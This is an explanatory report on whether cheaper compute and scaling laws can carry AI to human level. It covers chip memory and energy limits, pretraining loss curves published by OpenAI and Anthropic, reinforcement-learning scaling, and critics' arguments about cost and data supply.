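An AI chip's fast arithmetic is of little use if it has to wait for data, most of which is kept on separate memory chips. Across the chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 62% a year, while memory size and *bandwidth*, the data the memory can deliver per second, each grew about 23%. Per dollar of launch price, arithmetic speed grew 41% a year, memory size 9% and bandwidth 8%. After ten years at those rates, a dollar would buy 31 times as much arithmetic speed but only about twice as much bandwidth.

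The largest recent jump in memory bandwidth came in 2016, when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor. Bandwidth more than doubled in one generation. But according to Constantin, the most advanced HBM cost $120 a gigabyte in 2023, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. Taller stacks also trap heat, which makes memory lose its data faster. The technology is still improving. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's newest version, HBM4, runs at 0.75 volts instead of 1.1, and that Samsung now makes the bottom layer of the stack with the more advanced process used for processors.

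Fetching data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations.

For every *token*, or piece of a word, that a language model writes, the chip running it has to read through the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a more specialised chip, gives the example of a model with 16 gigabytes of weights. Each token takes 3.85 milliseconds, of which 2.8 depend on the model's size and the rest is fixed overhead. Neither part is arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would hardly help. The problem is milder when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

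Forecasts based on memory bandwidth have been too pessimistic so far. In 2023, Constantin calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if bandwidth kept improving slowly and developers accepted at most a doubling of the time spent moving data. Training compute has instead grown about fivefold a year. Developers bought many more chips, each with its own memory, and rewrote their programs to fetch data less often. Epoch AI's more recent *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so newer hardware seems to be easing the memory constraint, at least for running agents.

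### How much room physics leaves

The least energy that computing could use is far below what chips use today. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor working this close to the limit would flip at random, because the thermal motion of atoms has about the same energy. Ho and colleagues assume that reliable switching takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

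They then estimate the least energy that an ordinary digital chip could use for one operation:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre of wire × length of each wire × wires × *V*²)

The first part is for the transistors, and the second is for charging the wires between them, which probably accounts for most of the power in today's chips. Ho and colleagues assumed 30 to 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation, and the same number of wires. They drew each quantity at random from its plausible range and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. The standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a 68% range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

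Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, or until about 2043. Efficiency has improved more slowly since the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's B300, from 2025, imply about 2.0 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, against 1.4 trillion for the H100, an improvement of about 45% in three years. But comparing 16-bit performance puts the B300 at a disadvantage, because Nvidia designed it mainly for 4-bit arithmetic.

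*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit much closer, at about 0.1 picojoules per operation, only seven times better than the H100. It cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their central estimate for a 16-bit operation is about 0.003 picojoules, so a sevenfold limit looks too pessimistic. Their estimate also leaves out circuits that recover the energy of each switch and circuits that compute with light. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) reports a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude between the speed of current technology and its ultimate physical limit. But nobody knows how to build machines anywhere near that limit, so the figure doesn't help forecast the next few decades.

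Energy could limit how far the cost of computing falls well before chips reach a physical limit. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the same computing speed became 54 times cheaper to buy, as in the central ten-year forecast, but energy efficiency did not improve, the hardware would cost about $560 and the electricity would still cost $3,000, so the total would fall only ninefold. Price-performance forecasts that count only the chip therefore apply to the total cost of computing only if efficiency improves as well.

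### Which gains designers can repeat

AI chips have improved much faster than transistor density. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues trace to a comparison between the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations. They object to comparing different precisions in this way. The figure can be split into approximate parts, using the 125 trillion operations a second of the V100, the 2017 chip that introduced Nvidia's circuits for matrix arithmetic:

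| Source of the gain | Factor | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | At most two more halvings, down to a single bit |
| Skipping zeros in the data | 2 | Mostly not, and it works only when at least half the values are zero |
| Joining two dies | 2 | Yes, but each die adds cost and power |
| Adding matrix circuits (P100 to V100) | 6.6 | Mostly not |
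| Everything else, including smaller transistors, larger matrix circuits and more power | 10 | Partly |

Nvidia has also made room by removing circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific programs need but AI does not. The B300 has few of these circuits left to remove. Even so, the last row of the table shows a tenfold gain in the seven years after the V100, or 39% a year, which is almost exactly the pace of Moore's Law, though smaller transistors produced only part of that gain.

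Defenders of the trend reply that AI companies buy computing speed, not transistors, and that price-performance kept rising after the cost of a transistor stopped falling. Lower-precision arithmetic doesn't explain the rise, because Epoch AI's measure excludes gains from it and still shows growth of 49% a year. But the measure includes gains from the switch to matrix circuits, and the nine-year comparison behind the ten-year forecast begins with the P100, just before that switch.

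Removing the whole 6.6-fold step would shrink the 37-fold improvement since 2016 to 5.6-fold, or 21% a year, which is slower than the slowest decade Nordhaus found after 1945. The central forecast for the next ten years would fall from 54-fold to about 7-fold. This correction is probably too large, because Nvidia's best chips were also getting more expensive, so the step gave buyers less than 6.6 times as much speed per dollar.

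It also assumes that designers will find no comparable improvement in the next ten years. André DeHon, a computer engineer interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?*, argues that decades of cheap transistors encouraged engineers to rely on brute force and neglect cleverer designs. If he is right, large one-off gains may remain. A forecaster in 2016 who counted only repeatable gains would have missed the matrix circuits, which arrived a year later.

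## The case for the scaling hypothesis

Cheaper computation brings human-level AI closer only if models keep improving as developers use more of it. People who expect this make a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a model's pretraining loss falls by a predictable amount each time developers add compute. The strong claim, which is the scaling hypothesis itself, is that scale is enough to reach human-level AI. Experiments have supported the weak claim over an enormous range of compute, but none so far could settle the strong one. Its supporters rely instead on an argument about what a model must learn in order to predict well, and on the abilities models have already shown.

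### AI as a hardware problem

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to the scaling hypothesis by working with computers that were too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe couldn't handle even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs (he joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins"). In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second.

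That estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works much as the retina does, and it covers only the hardware. Moravec expected the programs to follow because of AI's history. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, turned this into a general rule. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1970s speech recognition, for example, statistical methods that needed far more computation beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Researchers kept making the mistake of relying on built-in knowledge because they designed for the computers they had. Such knowledge helps on a fixed machine, but much faster machines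 arrived soon after a typical project ended. Sutton's rule therefore depends on computation getting cheaper or developers spending more. It also leaves open whether anyone has yet found methods that are general enough.

Gwern (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they probably had. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion *parameters* (another name for weights), 117 times as many as GPT-2, and cost roughly $5 million to train. OpenAI had barely changed the design, yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without being trained for it. Gwern concluded that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger networks.

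Gwern also described a "weak scaling hypothesis", which differs from the weak form above. It holds that researchers will have to invent the brain's modules one at a time and can then enlarge each one. Gwern attributed this view to the AI company DeepMind.

### How loss falls with scale

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each case the error followed a *power law*:

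error ∝ (amount of data)^−*β*

Under a power law, the error falls by the same percentage each time the dataset grows by the same factor. The exponent *β* ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the task, so ten times the data cut the error by 15% to 55%. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but left *β* almost unchanged. This suggests that a new design gives a one-off gain and barely changes the percentage by which more data reduces the error.

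Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws for model size, data and compute, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The law for compute, *C*, was

loss = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

where *C*₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is the 11% reduction mentioned earlier. The improvement is steady but expensive. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.050), or about a million, times as much compute.

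GPT-3 followed almost the same line, with an exponent of 0.048. Its loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 compared with about 2.3, both measured using natural logarithms. Gwern estimated that the loss had halved from about 3.3, but that figure is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2. If anything, the correction helps Gwern's case, since GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought.

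A pure power law can't hold forever, because it eventually takes the loss to zero. Nobody can predict every word of a text they haven't read, so some error must remain however large the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this floor in their formula. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

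where *N* is now the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the floor. The next term is the penalty for using a network of limited size, and the last is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text.

Developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so compute is roughly 6*ND*, and on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. The 2020 paper had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 (the square root of ten). They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed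 DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

Their fitted constants contained an error, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again:

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
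| *E*, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| *α* | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| *β* | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The published constants fitted the recovered data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants imply that the best model is roughly half Chinchilla's size. The corrected constants imply about 73 billion parameters, which is very close to its actual size. The correction therefore strengthened the paper's main advice, which Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached by two other methods.

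### A tenfold increase in compute

Suppose a developer repeats Chinchilla's training with ten times the compute, split equally between a larger model and more text. The corrected formula gives:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
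| Penalty for model size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

The loss falls by only 2.7%, compared with 11% under the 2020 law. The two results are compatible because most of Chinchilla's loss is the floor, which no amount of compute can remove. For a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, whose loss is much further above the floor, the same formula gives a fall of about 10%.

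The avoidable loss, the part above the floor, falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. If abilities depend on this part, measuring progress as a percentage of total loss makes it look much slower at large scale than it is. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 49 times the compute, or 2.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year. But the floor is a fitted number that can't be observed directly, and it differs between collections of text.

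Developers also no longer use the split that is best for training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that leading developers train models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. A small model trained for longer takes more compute to train than the formula's optimum with the same loss, but less compute to run.

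### Forecasts made before the result

A curve with several adjustable constants will usually fit the data used to fit it. An out-of-sample test is harder to pass, because the forecaster has to fix the formula beforehand and then predict the loss of a model well outside the range of the models used to derive it.

GPT-3 came close to such a test, because its loss stayed near the earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter one. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, its developers predicted its final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to runs that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction was accurate when they tested the finished model on code from OpenAI's own systems, which they had kept out of the training data. The method also worked for one ability, predicting how often GPT-4 would solve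 a set of programming problems.

This is strong evidence for the weak form, with two qualifications. OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish and might not have published a failed one. The small runs also used the same methods as the large one. A forecast of this kind applies to only one training recipe, so developers need a new one when they change the data or the design. They still find such forecasts useful. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

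### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026 the leading companies treated their pretraining losses as trade secrets. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and agree on safety standards tied to it. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's record. The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from a Chinese technology outlet's report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

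| Company | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

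As the loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.99 to 0.732, the typical (geometric mean) probability they gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 48%.

Anthropic's much lower numbers don't mean that its models predict better. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own private code, which Anthropic doesn't have, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can rise even when it predicts the whole text equally well. Percentage falls in loss aren't comparable either, because each test has its own unknown minimum loss. Each curve can show only how one company's models have changed.

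The change at OpenAI was abrupt. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the company's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the change was smaller. It fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.025 in the seven months to the unreleased November model, or about 0.043 a year. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may come from dating, since the November model appears on the chart before any public release.

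Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives two reasons for caution about the shape of OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend could be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

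If the bend is real, the long flat stretch before it may reflect a lack of added compute rather than a failure of scaling. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A flat curve counts against a scaling law only if developers were adding compute, and OpenAI apparently was not adding much to pretraining. gw (2026), a forum commenter, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, released a model in early 2026 that combined two years of research, and then quickly put its unused computing capacity to work. GPT-4.5 fits this account, since it was the one much larger model of the flat period and its loss was clearly lower than that of the models around it.

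However, both charts have time on the horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the curve as confirming his title but wished that OpenAI had plotted the same losses against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods and data.

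Better methods and data probably account for much of the recent growth in ability. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who co-led the 2020 study, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. The same report says Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and later stages of training.

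Patel and Han measured the effect of better recipes directly, though only on small models. They trained combinations of published model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think new designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't detect.

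The loss curves are therefore good evidence that pretraining is still improving, but weak evidence for any particular scaling exponent. A fixed amount of physical compute now produces a much better model than the 2020 or 2022 formulas imply.

### Why better prediction might be enough

Defending the strong form requires explaining why falling loss should lead to human-level ability. Gwern argues for this link by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. A model that guesses at random among all possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space appears lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, whole sentences start to make sense.

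After that, the errors are rare but need more understanding to fix. Any reader would notice the mistake in a story where Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, yet a model that always picked the right pronoun would score less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guessed. Keeping track of which characters are alive, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, improves the average by even less. People score about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that to match them on every kind of text, a model would have to learn the logic, causality and psychology that people use to predict it.

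A network might instead memorise its training text. Gwern argues that memorising becomes inefficient as the data grow. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take no more room than a procedure for addition, but it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. With enough varied examples, the simplest network that predicts sums correctly is one that can add.

Gwern had long found this argument logical but unconvincing. Low enough loss might guarantee intelligence, but reaching it could take more text than exists or a network many orders of magnitude larger than anyone could build. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because useful abilities appeared at a price a company could afford. The case for the strong form therefore rests partly on a track record, which has grown since 2020. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

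Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that this kind of record can't test the hypothesis. The weak version of the hypothesis, in which error falls as a power law in compute, makes exact predictions that an experiment could contradict. The strong version holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. Since it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when, supporters can count every new ability as a success and explain every missing one by saying models are still too small.

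Pachocki has since made a slightly more testable prediction, that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's models passed through that range and gained few new abilities, supporters would have to explain a failed prediction. But he too gives a loss without naming the abilities, so deciding whether the prediction had failed would take a good deal of judgement.

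### Scaling reinforcement learning and answering time

Developers now add compute after pretraining as well. One way is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Another is to let a finished model do more calculation for each answer, usually by having it write out a long chain of reasoning first.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first model trained this way on a large scale. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and likewise for the compute used to answer. With a single attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, a useful gain, but one that required 64 times as much compute for answering.

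The most careful published measurements of reinforcement learning come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that the share of problems solved followed an S-curve instead of a power law:

share solved = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the share the model solves at the start, *R*max is the ceiling it approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. The formula, fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, closely predicted the second half. This out-of-sample test covered only a factor of two in compute, whereas the GPT-4 predictions covered a factor of a thousand or more.

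Some training recipes raised the ceiling, while others only reached it faster. A larger model had a higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's best result with about a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore seem to work better together than either would alone. But the S-curve means that adding compute to a single recipe eventually stops helping, so further progress depends on harder problems, better recipes or larger models.

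The loss figures from 2026 make it possible to compare these sources of progress in released models. 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

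GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mainly through a larger pretraining run. o1 gained 15.5 points with almost no change in loss, and o3 gained 22. For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5 on the public version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The comparison with GPT-4o can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of answering time, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer.

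The wider trend fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread he still updates, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, and neither has doubled again. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later. In that case, Anthropic's speed-up would be a single step rather than the start of a continuing acceleration.

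How far this evidence supports the strong form depends on what counts as enlarging a known kind of network. Anyone who expected next-word prediction alone to be enough has to explain why models with the same loss differ so much in ability. Sutton's broader version avoids this problem because he named learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and reasoning models use more of both. But his version also allows for new methods, such as large-scale training on reasoning, that researchers must first get working. A forecaster who relies on it can't estimate the compute needed for human-level AI from a pretraining curve alone, and the longest published curve for reinforcement learning covers a single run of 100,000 chip-hours.

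## The case against relying on scale

Critics of the scaling hypothesis rarely dispute that pretraining loss falls as developers add compute. They argue that lower loss doesn't reliably bring useful abilities, that each further improvement costs too much, that developers are running out of training text, and that recent progress owes more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. Most of their evidence bears on the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that scale is enough to reach human-level AI, and doesn't undermine the weak form.

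### From lower loss to useful abilities

A developer who wants to know what a large model will be able to do can try to predict its test scores from the losses of smaller models. For some tasks, the scores follow a simple curve:

task score = *a* × *e*^(*c* × loss) + *b*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers fit separately for each task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by going back to 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as loss improved, or showed no clear pattern.

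How well loss predicts ability also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues tested how well models trained on two public collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on web text, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on computer code. OpenAI measured all its published losses on its own code, so they could be a poor guide to other abilities.

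Some of the irregular results probably reflect the experiments more than the models. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend among models with up to a billion parameters, but a trend appeared in another study whose models covered a wider range of losses. Models with the same pretraining loss also tend to get similar scores, even when they differ in size. The findings therefore give a strong reason not to forecast any one skill from loss, but a weaker reason to doubt that average ability will rise. However, human-level AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so a forecaster can't ignore the tasks with irregular results.

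Sudden jumps in ability, which researchers call *emergence*, are especially hard to forecast, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. Steady improvement on each step of a task can look like a sudden gain on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If it completes each step with probability *p*, its score is *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 35% when *p* is 0.9 and 82% when *p* is 0.98.

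Lourie and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which a different scoring method removed some of these jumps, and a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which others remained. A forecaster who can measure the separate steps gets some warning of a jump. But employers usually pay for a finished task, so a gain can be abrupt in practice even if a finer measure rises smoothly.

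Loss is an even looser guide to the ability of released models, because developers keep training them after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, yet 机器之心 reports that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The loss of OpenAI's models, by contrast, fell sharply in 2026 without a matching speed-up in measured capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers don't yet agree on why capability didn't keep pace.

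An older version of this objection questions whether predicting text is the right goal. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, written when GPT-3 was the main example of a large language model, observes that even GPT-1 could predict the next word more accurately than people can. But GPT-1 was far below human level at answering questions, so matching people's accuracy at prediction isn't enough. Gwern's argument holds up only because it sets the stricter standard of matching people on every kind of text.

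The essay also questioned whether a system trained to write unsurprising text could do original research. That doubt now looks wrong, at least for mathematics, because in 2026 AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Critics can reply that reinforcement learning was responsible. Pachocki disagrees, describing the methods that developers add to pretraining as "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that pretraining produces. The mathematical results don't show which kind of training was responsible, because the models had both.

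Mathematics is also unusual in that software can check a proof and reward a model for a correct one. No such check exists for managing a team or choosing a business strategy. So the proofs are good evidence that models built on text prediction can go beyond what people have written, but weaker evidence that the same methods will reach human level in every kind of work.

### The cost of each further improvement

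Under the 2020 scaling law, halving a model's loss takes about a million times as much compute. Toby Ord argues that a power law with such a small exponent is a poor basis for continued progress, because each step requires enormous inputs. This conclusion can hold even if the weak form of the scaling hypothesis is correct.

The small exponent matters less when compute grows quickly. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers loss by 7.7% a year. If compute grew only 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar has recently improved, loss would fall by 2.0% a year. Exponential growth in compute keeps loss falling steadily despite diminishing returns, but only while someone keeps paying for that growth.

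In October 2025, Ord extended the argument to reinforcement learning, using the charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. Giving o1 about 100 times as much compute for answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. About 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord then combined these slopes with earlier estimates of how answering time compares with pretraining:

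| Where developers add compute | Increase needed to raise the score from 20% to 80% | Increase equivalent to 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is roughly what separated each of the early GPT models from the next.

Reinforcement learning was still an inexpensive way to improve models at first because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model already used equal amounts in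 July 2025. Ord concluded that the inexpensive gains were nearly over and that progress from adding compute would slow.

Progress did not slow in the year that followed. On Anthropic's capability index, scores rose 10.5 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to 机器之心, the company's best score rose 16.4 points in the five months from Fable 5, released in June 2026, to an unreleased model in November. Counting a model before its release makes the recent pace look somewhat faster, but the difference between the two rates is large.

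Ord's figures for reinforcement learning could still be roughly right. He treated growth in pretraining as stalled, but pretraining loss then began to fall faster. He also estimated slopes from a few published curves, and a better training recipe can change both the slope and the ceiling. His analysis is better evidence about the cost of repeating the methods of 2025 than about the methods developers have adopted since.

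Another drawback of longer answers, which Ord also stresses, is that someone has to pay for them every time a model is used, whereas developers pay for training once. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. On a set of difficult science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test, so some of the apparent improvement in AI reflects greater expense.

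But the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year over the same period. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years, so an ability that is expensive at first may soon be cheap enough for ordinary work. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

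Supporters of scaling also reply that a small fall in loss can matter a great deal. On OpenAI's test, loss fell only 16%, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for the model that, according to overfeed.news, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But loss is an average per token, so the differences add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens, an improvement of 0.15 makes the correct text *e*¹⁵, or about three million, times more probable. One wrong step can ruin a proof or a program, so small gains in reliability at each step can decide whether it works.

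This reply weakens the argument from percentages but doesn't remove the problem of cost. Scale might be enough to reach human-level AI and still require more compute than anyone will buy. Ord's objection therefore counts against the strong form as a practical forecast, even if it doesn't refute it in principle.

### The supply of text

The best-known scaling laws assume that developers always have fresh text to train on. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) classifies both the 2020 and the 2022 formulas under this assumption and treats limited data as a separate case. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

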